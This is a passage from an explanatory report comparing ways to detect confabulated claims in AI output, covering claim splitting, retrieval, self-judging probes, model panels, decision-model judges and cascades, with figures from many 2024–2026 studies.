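Every model did worse on the new claims in every domain, by 2.0 to 26.7 percentage points. Each figure is based on about 200 claims, so chance could explain the smallest drops, but not a drop in all 24 comparisons. The new claims are also longer, so the team rewrote some ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style. The models rejected these about as often as the originals, which suggests that length isn't the cause.

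Newer models may do better, but size alone did not solve the problem. The largest model tested from the openly available Qwen3 family, with 32 billion parameters, rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims about clinical trials but only 73.4% of the new ones. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly reports that the checker tended to accept a complex statement on partial evidence when the method failed to split it.

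The Claude models look robust partly because they reject more claims of every kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 52.6% of the true claims about charts, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Balanced accuracy on the true claims and the new false ones together is 67.9% for Claude and 68.1% for Gemini. The two models are within two points of each other on trials and tables.

### Are the facts missing, or the combination?

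A model might accept these claims because it misses a fact in the source, or because it identifies the facts but doesn't combine them. To find out which, Liu and colleagues gave the models the source and some of the true statements from step 2.

When the team supplied the five separate observations, the models performed about the same on clinical trials, slightly better on tables and worse on charts. Adding the statements that combine observations produced moderate gains. When the team also supplied the conclusions, the models rejected nearly all the false claims about trials and tables. On charts, their performance only returned to its starting level, perhaps because the written descriptions interfered with reading the image.

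The researchers conclude that the models have the facts but can't combine them without help. The experiment supports this, but less strongly than it seems. The false claim came from altering one higher-level statement, so the full set of statements includes the true version of the altered one. For the breast cancer trial, one of the higher-level statements is that only Japanese women are eligible. A model given this statement only has to spot the contradiction.

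That example also requires little combining, since one line of the trial report rules out the claim. A model that accepts the claim has neglected a less prominent part. The chart example does require combining, because the reader has to compare the two systems at many noise levels. The study doesn't count how many of the 583 claims are of each kind.

In a second experiment, the team varied the instructions for Gemini 3.0 Flash. A lenient prompt told it not to reject a claim just because evidence was missing, and a strict prompt told it to reject any claim with an unsupported part. Two further prompts also told it to split the claim into its parts first.

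Stricter prompts led Gemini to reject more of the new false claims, but also more true ones. It rejected the most claims when it split them into parts and applied the strict rule, and the fewest when it split them and applied the lenient rule. Even with the strictest prompt, Gemini was worse at rejecting the new false claims than the ordinary ones. Training a small Qwen model on compound examples also made it reject more claims of all kinds, but didn't make it better at telling true claims from false ones.

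Liu and colleagues also ran a small test of self-auditing. GPT-4o-mini answered about 200 science questions from GPQA Diamond and 200 mathematics problems from AIME, then judged its own answers. GPT-5-mini decided whether each objection identified the actual mistake. The published totals imply these counts:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
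| Science, ordinary prompt | 75 of 129 | 19 | 26 of 69 |
| Science, strict prompt | 88 of 129 | 24 | 30 of 69 |
| Mathematics, ordinary prompt | 117 of 173 | 30 | 6 of 27 |
| Mathematics, strict prompt | 131 of 173 | 38 | 8 of 27 |

With the strict prompt, the model caught more wrong answers, but it still gave the wrong reason for most rejections. An editor who acted on such an objection would often change something that was right and leave the error in place. The test is only indirect evidence about self-audits of compound claims, because GPT-4o-mini is an old model and the test used worked solutions rather than factual claims.

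### Rejecting a claim over a minor detail

Some checkers make the opposite mistake. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans how to check a claim, a second carries out the plan and a third verifies the result. The paper compares using the same model for all three agents with using GPT-20B, a different and fairly small model, as the verifier.

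One claim from a financial report was that a company's international franchising revenue had risen by 40.6% because more stores were open, despite inflation and intense competition from various sectors. The documents confirmed the rise and mentioned inflation, but contained nothing explicit about the competition. GPT-20B rejected the whole claim. Verifiers that used the same model as the rest of the system accepted it, treating the revenue figure as essential and the competition as background.

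Saha and colleagues found this over-strictness with base models of every size they tested. They also describe verifiers that were too strict about numbers and comparisons. For example, GPT-20B rejected a claim that a credit facility had grown to $750 million because the figure in the documents was $729.2 million. They don't report how common each type of error was. Using GPT-20B as a separate verifier lowered accuracy on financial claims from about 76% to 72% with the largest base model, which has 235 billion parameters, but raised it from about 62% to 70% with a base model of eight billion parameters.

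Whether GPT-20B made a mistake on the franchising claim depends on what the check is for. Someone who wants to know if revenue rose would accept the claim, while someone looking for confabulations would want to know about the competition, since a model may have invented it. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure when a verifier accepts a claim because its main point holds. Saha and colleagues don't discuss whether the documents support the claim's stated cause, the larger number of stores. A verifier that only needs the revenue figure to be right would also accept an invented cause.

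The instructions were also open to interpretation. The prompts for some tests included the instruction that unverifiable side details shouldn't outweigh a supported main claim. The prompts for the tests on financial reports required the verifier to reject a claim if any "essential" part lacked support, but didn't define "essential". The verifier could answer only "support" or "refute", so it couldn't report that the revenue figure was right but the competition was unconfirmed. A separate verdict for each part would give an editor both pieces of information.

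### When splitting helps

Splitting a claim gives each part its own verdict, as FActScore does with long texts, but it doesn't reliably improve the overall verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change when GPT-4 judged the parts separately, though this took two to four times as much computation. For claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved F1 by 31.6%, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it made the verdicts worse because some sub-questions led the model away from the central fact.

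Hu and colleagues tried to explain such contradictions by comparing several checkers, with and without splitting, on single claims from Wikipedia and on longer answers from ChatGPT. FActScore's method splits a text as finely as possible, while VeriScore's extracts only statements that a checker can verify. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent.

| | Not split | VeriScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
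| AlignScore on Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck on Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck on ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini on ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, FActScore's splitting helped the weak checker slightly and cost the strong one nearly nine points. Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula for the change in accuracy:

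$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1 - E) - A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$

Here A(k) is the checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, k_o is the complexity of the original claim, and k_d is the average complexity of its parts. The term e_r is the chance that a poor search leads to a wrong verdict on the unsplit claim, and E is the combined chance of an error from splitting the claim and from searching for every part.

Suppose e_r is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak checker is 60% accurate on whole claims and 80% accurate on their parts, splitting the claims raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong checker is 85% accurate on whole claims and 90% accurate on their parts, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 81% to 77%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure E or e_r, so the formula explains their results but can't predict whether splitting will help in a new case.

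They also built texts from one to nine claims taken from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of parts. For single claims, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For texts made of six claims, it rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with two parts, then returned to 0.68 with nine. It therefore makes sense to stop splitting well before each word is checked separately. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also argues that a fixed splitting rule works badly when claims contain very different numbers of facts.

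### Splitting without losing the context

Hu and colleagues list four ways splitting goes wrong. It can leave out context, including causal and comparative relations. It can produce vague parts, such as "the research found an improvement". It can also break a simple fact into redundant fragments or change the meaning. When GPT-4o reviewed the parts for these errors and revised them, the balanced accuracy of FActScore's splitting on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

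Claimify, a method that Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, developed at Microsoft, tries to prevent some of these errors. It works through an answer sentence by sentence:

1. Selection. A model removes anything that nobody could verify, such as an opinion.
2. Disambiguation. It looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning and uses the question and the surrounding text to choose between them. If readers probably wouldn't agree on the meaning, it sets the whole sentence aside.
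3. Decomposition. It splits the clarified sentence into claims that make sense by themselves, and puts any context it has added in square brackets.

This might turn the sentence about Song into "The fresh session scored higher than the second self-review [in Song's 2026 experiment with Claude]". The brackets mark context that the model inferred, which may be wrong. A person still needs to read the sentences that Claimify sets aside as ambiguous, since they may also contain invented claims.

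Metropolitansky and Larson count a claim as having enough context if adding more would not change the verdict. In one of their examples, John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulation. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker may wrongly reject the claim. Their test therefore checks the claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible, and compares the verdicts.

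Adding too much context also causes errors. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim contains only her name, a checker may accept it based on a page about a different Ann Jansson. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. But if the claim also includes her date of birth and her club, a page that omits those details no longer fully supports it, and a checker may reject a true statement.

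They measured this second problem with artificial evidence that supported the main fact but left out one added detail. When a model simply rewrote claims to stand alone, 13.4% of them changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% under a more restrictive prompt. The researchers reviewed these cases by hand and judged the added detail excessive in 72.5% and 43.8% of them respectively, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. They recommend adding only enough detail to identify the subject, and choosing details that many sources mention.

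### What the separate parts can't show

Even well-written parts can all pass a check when the text as a whole is false. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of "Dick Hanley", written by Llama-2-13B, that combines a swimmer born in 1936 with an American football figure who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each statement for one man or the other, so FActScore gives the biography 100%.

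D-FActScore, a corrected version of FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. For biographies of people with ambiguous names, human annotators using this method gave 8% to 16% lower scores to the models that mixed people up. The same mistake could affect legal citations, where an extractor might combine the holding of one case with the docket number of another that has a similar name.

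In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested false relations more directly. They took 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini retell the same events in a different order. In one original summary, Mike's violence led Amy to leave him, and she later went out with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so Amy appears to have provoked the violence, even though each event is still true by itself.

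The table compares three ways of separating the true summaries from the reordered ones, all using GPT-4o-mini.

| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FActScore, which checks the facts separately | 0.505 |
| Judging the whole text at once | 0.642 |
| DoveScore, which checks the facts and their order | 0.653 |

Splitting the text reduced the check to guessing. DoveScore, the researchers' own method, restores some of the lost information by comparing the order of events in the text with their order in the source:

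$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, α is the share of facts that are events, and S_EO is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose a text contains eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but only 40% of the event pairs are in the right order. Its FActScore is 100%, while its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 52%.

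DoveScore does only about one point better than judging the whole text, and slightly worse when very few events have moved. It also checks only one kind of relation, the order of events. The events in the sentence about Song are in the right order, so DoveScore would pass the false "because".

### Is retrieval enough?

For the most part, only retrieval can settle the facts in a compound claim, because none of the other checks can reliably confirm an obscure sample size or publication date. But the retrieved facts still have to be combined, and models can get this wrong. In Liu's experiments, Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 39% of the new false claims about charts even though it already had the relevant source.

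Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied this last step with 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. The team split the rumours into 1,169 parts. Annotators judged each part and marked the sentences in news articles that justified their verdict. The team then left out the unresolved rumours and had Qwen3-14B judge whether each of the others was true or false.

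| What the model received | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 60.7 |
| The parts with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 61.2 |
| The parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 65.6 |
| The parts with no verdicts, each with its own evidence | 62.2 |
| The parts with a model's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 64.3 |
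| The parts with a model's verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 44.1 |

Splitting a claim into parts helped most when each part came with its own evidence and a correct verdict. It made almost no difference when all the evidence was repeated after every part, and it did serious harm when the verdicts were unreliable. On two other datasets, the model received the parts without verdicts and with all the evidence repeated. Balanced accuracy fell from 74.5% to 71.2% on general fact-checks and barely changed on claims about COVID-19.

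In the third row, the most relevant one here, Qwen3-14B had the right evidence and the right verdict for every part, but it still judged only about two thirds of the rumours correctly. Some of these errors may come from the model's small size or from the data, since different people labelled the rumours and their parts, and the articles covered only the first two days of each event. Even so, giving the model the right verdict for each part didn't guarantee that it would judge the whole rumour correctly.

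Akhter and colleagues recommend checkers that answer "unverified" when they are unsure, because a wrong verdict on one part can mislead the final step. Their own results don't clearly support this advice. A more cautious checker led to a balanced accuracy of 59.6%, compared with 64.3% for one that gave definite verdicts more often, and both figures varied a lot between runs. A checker that rarely gives a definite verdict avoids false alarms partly by missing errors. The cautious checker caught only 4% of the false parts, compared with 31% for the other.

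Once somebody has found the relevant passages, a self-audit, a fresh session or a panel can do the final step of comparing them. A panel may not add much, however, since all eight models in Liu's experiment had the same weakness. Nobody has yet measured how often those models accept the same false claims.

Whoever combines the answers needs to treat the relation between the parts as a separate question. For the sentence about Song, the first four questions concern the date, the number of texts, the scores and the context length, and each can be answered from a single passage. The fifth is whether the two conditions differed only in context length. To answer it, the judge has to see the descriptions of both conditions side by side. The conditions also differed in other ways, so an editor can keep the four facts but should cut the "because".

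## How do the checks compare on the same claims, and what does combining them gain?

The best way to rank self-audits, fresh-session critiques, panels and document checks would be to run all four on the same claims, but no published study appears to have done this. Several studies have compared two or three kinds of check on shared material, which is more informative than comparing scores from separate papers.

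The same model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark. Jev 1.13.0, a commercial model that judges whether a document supports a claim, has a published balanced accuracy of 78.7% on the test claims of the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) measured 73.3% on 495 of the benchmark's development claims. A five-point gap between checks that different teams tested on different claims may therefore not mean that one check is better.

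### Self-judging, repeated sampling and a probe

*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using a model to check its own answers. Four openly available models answered questions from four public sets, and the team used the answer keys to label each answer true or false. For self-judging, the model could reply only "Yes" or "No", and for repeated sampling it gave 15 answers. The third method, a probe, reads the model's internal activations.

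The table gives the macro-F1 of each method in per cent, averaged over the four sets. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting true answers and one for detecting false ones.

| | Self-judging | Repeated sampling | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.1 | 66.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.4 | 68.5 | 74.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.3 | 66.1 | 73.9 |

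The probe has the highest average for every model. Self-judging is far behind repeated sampling for the two small models but about level with it for the two larger ones. The methods look more alike when compared by plain accuracy, which for Llama-3.1-70B is 78.0% for self-judging, 77.3% for repeated sampling and 79.7% for the probe.

Each layer of a language model represents every word piece in a text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The last piece's hidden state can include information from everything before it, so it roughly summarizes the question and answer. The probe is a small neural network that takes this hidden state from one layer as input. It relies on patterns in the numbers that tend to accompany false answers, rather than on the model's written assessment of its answer.

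Those patterns partly depend on the kind of question. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B's probe on three of the sets and tested it on the fourth, its average fell from 73.9 to 65.8, and it did worse than repeated sampling on every set. The comparison slightly favours repeated sampling because the team tuned its cut-off on labelled validation answers, but repeated sampling needs no other training. A probe is a good choice for a company that runs its own model and has labelled answers to similar kinds of question, but it is less suitable for text on an unfamiliar subject.

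Mi and colleagues also combined the probe with self-judging. They trained a second probe to predict whether the model's verdict on its own answer was right, using the model's activations from when it gave that verdict. If the model judges its answer correct, the answer is true exactly when the verdict is right, and if it judges its answer wrong, the answer is true exactly when the verdict is wrong. Training pushed the two probes towards predictions that fit this rule.

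For Llama-3.1-8B, the combination raised macro-F1 from 73.9 to 75.2 on familiar question sets and from 65.8 to 69.0 on unfamiliar ones. Only the first probe has to run after training, so the improvement requires no extra calls to the model. All these results are for short answers to questions, and none of the methods had access to documents.

### A benchmark that includes retrieval

*HalluScan* comes closest to a full comparison because it tests retrieval alongside self-audits and a separate judge, but it doesn't test a model panel or a fresh-session critique. Four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answered 150 questions, and six methods scored the 600 answers.

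| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model rates its own claims | 0.688 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.638 |
| A classifier compares the claims with the context | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 |
| A separate model judges the answer | 0.510 |
| Retrieved evidence | 0.454 |

The retrieval method gave nearly every answer the same score, about 0.94, so it hardly distinguished between them. Its AUROC of 0.454 therefore doesn't show that retrieval is worse than guessing. The benchmark also reversed the scores of the bottom three methods after finding that they tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious. Reversal turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so without it retrieval would have had 0.546 and come fourth.

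A bigger problem is that the table pools three question sets, on which the models got 93%, 74% and 2.5% of the answers wrong. A method that scored each answer only by which set it came from would have an AUROC of about 0.91, far above anything in the table. A high pooled AUROC may therefore mean only that a method recognises hard questions. Within individual sets, self-rating had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.72.

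The paper is also unclear about how the best-performing method works. It defines self-evaluation as a rating from 1 to 10 but later attributes the method's success to measuring the similarity between answers, which is a different method. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence for preferring self-audits and almost no evidence about document checks.

### Three readers, one document

A document check can use a panel to read the document. Hobbs and Hinson tested this with GauntletScore, a fact-checking system that their company, Genstrata, sells. They used the test part of LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. The system works as follows:

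1. A fast model determines what kind of claim it has received and what needs checking.
2. The system puts each part of the claim to different models, which it calls readers, as a question with a fixed set of answers. Readers A and B are inexpensive and read every claim.
3. Reader C, a general-purpose frontier model, also reads the claim unless A and B both find it supported with high confidence.
4. A fixed rule starts from even odds and adjusts them after each answer, with a limit on how much any one answer can count. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it.
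5. The system returns one of several verdicts. For the benchmark, only the highest, "Confirmed", counted as supported.

GauntletScore averaged 79.51% balanced accuracy over the eleven datasets. It beat reader A alone by 1.66 points (95% interval 0.80 to 2.53) and reader B alone by 2.17 (1.29 to 3.06). Each reader's score comes from one question with one wording, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. The best single model on the public leaderboard, Nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45%, which is practically the same.

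About half of GauntletScore's lead over reader A comes from one dataset, where each claim is a summary of a news article and runs to several sentences. Only 57 of these claims are unsupported, of which GauntletScore caught 33 and reader A caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which exposed a single wrong detail. On WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore did 3.9 points worse than reader A. It passed only 71% of the supported claims, while reader A passed 88%, often because GauntletScore rejected a fair paraphrase or objected to a trivial missing detail. AI agents, not people, examined these errors. Splitting claims thus caught more unsupported claims but also rejected more supported ones, as in other experiments on compound claims.

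Hobbs and Hinson tested reader C alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. The table shows the performance of every method on that sample, in per cent.

| | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 67.8 | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| Reader B | 66.6 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| Reader C | 79.5 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore | 77.5 | 82.5 | 80.0 |

GauntletScore leads reader C by 0.37 points, with an interval from −0.66 to 1.37, so it isn't clear that three readers are better than the best one. Experiments with panels that had no documents often also found no clear advantage over the best single member.

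The methods differ more in the errors they make. At these rates, in a batch of 100 unsupported and 900 supported claims, reader A would catch 68 unsupported claims and raise about 95 false alarms. GauntletScore would catch ten more and raise 63 more false alarms. Reader C would catch two more than GauntletScore and raise 25 more false alarms than it. If a person needs five minutes to look up each flagged claim, GauntletScore's 63 extra false alarms would take more than five hours, while running the models would probably cost a few dollars.

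GauntletScore is more lenient than reader C because two readers must agree before it counts a claim as contradicted. Readers A and B outvoted reader C on 175 of the 29,320 claims where only reader C found a contradiction, and they were right on 144 of them. A stricter rule that accepted reader C's finding alone would have caught the errors in the other 31, but it would also have wrongly flagged those 144.

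The makers took unusual care not to fit the system to the test. They chose its rules on separate development claims, then froze one version and committed to a stopping rule before running any test claim. Each test claim ran once, in random order, and they looked only at overall and per-dataset scores until the run was complete. They published the verdict on every claim and the scoring program, so anyone can check the score. But they kept the prompts, rules and readers' identities secret, so nobody else can repeat the test. The benchmark's labels are public, so the readers may have seen them in training.

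The test covers only how well GauntletScore checks a claim against a document it is given. The system normally also searches the web, weighs sources against one another and checks causal claims, but Hobbs and Hinson switched all of this off because the benchmark supplies a document for every claim. The result doesn't show whether the system would detect a nonexistent court case such as *Varghese*.

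### Judges that don't write

Readers A and B are decision models, a type of product that several companies released in 2026. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing text. This makes it much cheaper and faster than a chatbot.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, on 9,852 items from six datasets. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent. The cascade, explained below, combines the three best decision models for each type of error.

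| Type of error | Best decision model | Cascade | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a known fact | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Invented or unverifiable fact | 82.7 | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| Not supported by the supplied document | 82.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1 | 71.8 | 78.9 |

Judging every item cost $0.21 with the cheapest decision model, made by Perplexity, and $30.80 with GPT-6 Sol. The Perplexity model was also the most accurate decision model on four of the five types of error. GPT-6 Sol's main advantage was on errors that require the judge to compare several statements or check a list of instructions.

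The second row is the closest to confabulated claims, and the judges had no documents to consult for it. Most of its items come from a dataset in which GPT-4o planted errors, such as an invention called the "chromoflare device". The rest are passages in which people marked errors that ChatGPT and Llama had made on their own. All six judges scored 17 to 33 points lower on these natural errors. Perplexity's model had a balanced accuracy of 94.8% on the planted errors and 63.8% on the natural ones, while GPT-6 Sol had 92.6% and 68.4%. The two datasets also differ in other ways; for example, the natural errors include exaggerated opinions. Even so, a judge's score on planted errors can greatly overstate how well it detects the errors that models make in ordinary use.

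When the judges had a document, Perplexity's model and GPT-6 Sol had the same balanced accuracy, but Perplexity's model missed more of the bad responses (31.5% versus 5.9%) and GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged more of the good ones (28.8% versus 3.2%). Perplexity's model caught 96% of responses with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one, so it could easily miss a single invented fact in an otherwise accurate text.

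The team tried three ways of combining decision models:

- In a majority vote, three models judge every item.
- In arbitration, two models judge the item and a third decides only if they disagree. The verdict is always the same as in a majority vote, because a third vote can't change the result when two already agree, and it cost about half as much.
- In a confidence cascade, the most accurate model decides unless its confidence is low. It passes its least certain items to the second model, which can pass some on to the third.

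The vote was about one point better than the best single model on the two types of factual error and worse on the other three. The cascade beat the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 points on the first three types in the table. A weaker model can help if it does better on the items that the stronger one does poorly on. The team chose the best settings on the same items it used for scoring, but choosing them on separate items lowered the results by at most 0.52 points.

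### What a cascade saves

More often, a cascade starts with a cheap check and sends only the doubtful claims to a more expensive one. If the first check costs c₁ per claim, the second costs c₂, and a share e of the claims goes on to the second, the average cost per claim is

$$c_1 + e \cdot c_2$$

In Do Rosario and Atef's experiment, Jev cost about $0.05 per 1,000 claims and GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, cost $8.93. Checking every claim with Jev and sending the doubtful 30% to Astra should therefore cost 0.05 + 0.3 × 8.93 = $2.73 per 1,000 claims, about 70% less than using Astra for everything. The actual cost was $2.92, because the doubtful claims cost slightly more than average to judge.

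Screening claims with a first check saves much less work if that check is itself demanding. If it takes half as much work as the second check, sending on 30% of the claims saves only 20% compared with running the second check on every claim, and sending on half of them saves nothing. GauntletScore needed its third reader for about four claims in five, so running the readers in sequence avoided only about a fifth of the third reader's checks.

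In the experiment, both models judged the same 495 claims. The cascade used Jev's verdict when Jev's confidence was high enough and Astra's otherwise. Balanced accuracy, averaged over the eleven datasets, was 73.3% for Jev, 73.8% for Astra and 74.1% for the cascade, but with so few claims these differences are too small to rank the three methods. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra and 19.2% for the cascade. The cascade saved money partly by accepting more unsupported claims than Astra did, because it never sent Astra the claims that Jev had wrongly accepted with high confidence.

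Using Jev's confidence to choose which claims went to Astra also added little. Sending roughly the same share at random gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4% for $2.81. Choosing the doubtful claims did better than choosing at random at all six shares tested, but the margins could mostly be chance. A cascade needs a first check whose confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, which is harder than separating supported claims from unsupported ones. Jev's AUROC was 0.722 for the first task and 0.868 for the second. The company that employs do Rosario and Atef sells claim checking, but these results do little to promote the cascade.

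A separate study with a similar title, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), reports better results on general judging tasks, such as choosing the better of two answers. With a cut-off of 0.9, Jev would settle 3,744 items and pass 1,106 on to the next stage. Its confident verdicts were wrong 2.1% of the time on one benchmark and 6.5% on a harder one. Neither benchmark tests confabulated claims, so anyone building a cascade would still need to measure how often confident verdicts are wrong on the kind of text it will check.

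GPT-6 Sol would be a poor first stage in a cascade that accepts high-confidence verdicts without further checks. In the experiment with five decision models, it gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors.

### Why miss rates don't multiply

Two checks can also run in sequence so that a claim passes only if both approve it. Of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev missed 46 (23.2%) and Astra missed 28 (14.1%). They missed 24 of the same claims, compared with the six or seven expected if their misses were independent (0.232 × 0.141 = 3.3%).

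Multiplication assumes independent errors, and these weren't independent. Astra missed 24 of the 46 claims that got past Jev, or 52%, but only 4 of the 152 that Jev caught, or 3%. The correct calculation uses the first of these rates:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{Jev misses}) \times P(\text{Astra misses} \mid \text{Jev missed})$$

This gives 0.232 × 0.522 = 12.1%, which is 24 of the 198 claims. The second check's miss rate therefore has to be measured on the claims that get past the first. The false-agreement formula for panels gives the same result when the correlation between the two models' misses is 0.6.

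The combined miss rate can be higher than the product of the separate miss rates even when the checks don't influence each other. Suppose that half of all false claims are easy and half are hard, and that each of three checks misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each check then misses 40% overall, and multiplying those rates gives 0.4³ = 6.4%. But all three miss 0.1³ = 0.1% of the easy claims and 0.7³ = 34.3% of the hard ones, so the real combined rate is about 17%. The claims that get past the first check are mostly hard, and the later checks tend to miss those too. Someone who knows only the separate miss rates can be sure only that the combined rate is no higher than the lowest of them.

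The published counts for Jev and Astra also show the gains and losses from adding a second model's verdict. In the table, the second model judges only the claims on which its verdict could change the result, and the costs assume average prices. The percentages pool all 495 claims, so the balanced accuracies are higher than the averages over datasets given above.

| | Cost per 1,000 claims | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
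|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | $0.05 | 23.2% | 18.2% | 79.3% |
| Astra alone | $8.93 | 14.1% | 26.6% | 79.6% |
| Flag if either objects | $5.26 | 12.1% | 30.6% | 78.6% |
| Flag only if both object | $3.76 | 25.3% | 14.1% | 80.3% |

Neither way of combining the two models improves much on using one alone. Flagging a claim when either model objects catches four more unsupported claims than Astra alone but wrongly flags twelve more supported ones. Requiring both to object catches fewer unsupported claims than Astra alone but wrongly flags fewer supported ones. Flagging when either objects is cheaper than running Astra on every claim if Jev runs first, because Astra then checks only the claims Jev didn't flag. The saving would be smaller in an ordinary document with fewer unsupported claims than the 40% here, because Jev would pass more claims to Astra.

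Checks can share false alarms as well as misses. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of a system that checks medical answers against official guidelines. The audit found 113 cases in which two verifiers both wrongly rejected a claim. A rule like GauntletScore's, which accepts a contradiction when two readers agree, would not prevent such errors. The paper still recommends requiring two verifiers to approve each claim, since this would have stopped four of five errors that had slipped through, though it would also reject some correct claims.

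*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) concludes that decision models and language models also tend to make errors on the same items when they grade answers against a list of criteria. A jury of four judges beat its most accurate member by at most 2.3 points.

Checks that use different information may share fewer mistakes, because a model that has never learned a fact and a search engine that has indexed it err for different reasons. But none of these studies measured how many false claims a document check would catch after a self-audit or a panel had missed them. Predicting the gain from combining the checks would require that figure.

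### Which check should go first?

In a cascade, the first check matters most because its confident verdicts are final. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*. Llama-3.1-8B first answers a question from memory, and the answer goes through a self-check. If the confidence score is high enough, the system returns the answer without searching. Otherwise it searches trusted sources for the subject, then the open web if those are not enough, and writes a new answer from what it finds. It checks each claim in the new answer against the retrieved text, and returns an apology if neither search produces a supported answer.

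The system skipped retrieval for 20% of the questions in one general set. Its makers call this a success because it saved time without lowering quality, but they don't report how many of the answers given without retrieval were false. An error that the model is sure of would pass the self-check and never be checked against a document. The risk is considerable here because the system's model, Llama-3.1-8B, was one of the weaker models at judging their own output in Mi and colleagues' comparison, although that comparison used different prompts.

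Haque and colleagues measured the quality of the final answers, not how many false claims the system caught. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, compared each answer with the one Llama wrote without the system. It picked the system's answer 50% of the time on the general set and 84% of the time on questions about who held a position between certain dates. The 84% figure covers only 86 of the 150 questions, because the team ran out of search quota. Retrieval thus helped most with specific facts that a small model is unlikely to have memorised.

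It also introduced errors. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the system found pages about his victory in 2022 and confirmed the second win, although 2022 was his first. The pages were accurate, but the system didn't check the assumption in the question.

A panel can also judge claims after retrieval. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), two models from different companies check each claim against retrieved evidence. The model that extracts the claims and rewrites the summary doesn't vote, to avoid bias toward its own work. If the search finds nothing for a judge, that judge abstains instead of guessing from memory. This keeps the judges from approving a claim just because it sounds plausible, though they can still make the same errors in reading the evidence.

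Which check to run first depends on the claim. Searching court decisions for a legal citation takes seconds, so running a self-audit first saves little time and could let a fake case through. When the evidence is spread over several long documents, a quick first check can save much more time. But its verdict should be final only for kinds of claim where someone has measured how often its confident approvals are wrong.

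## How should such a comparison be designed and reported?

Anyone who wants to know which of the four checks works best on their own material has to test them. Most of the work is choosing the claims and finding out which are false before running any checks.

### Planted or natural errors?

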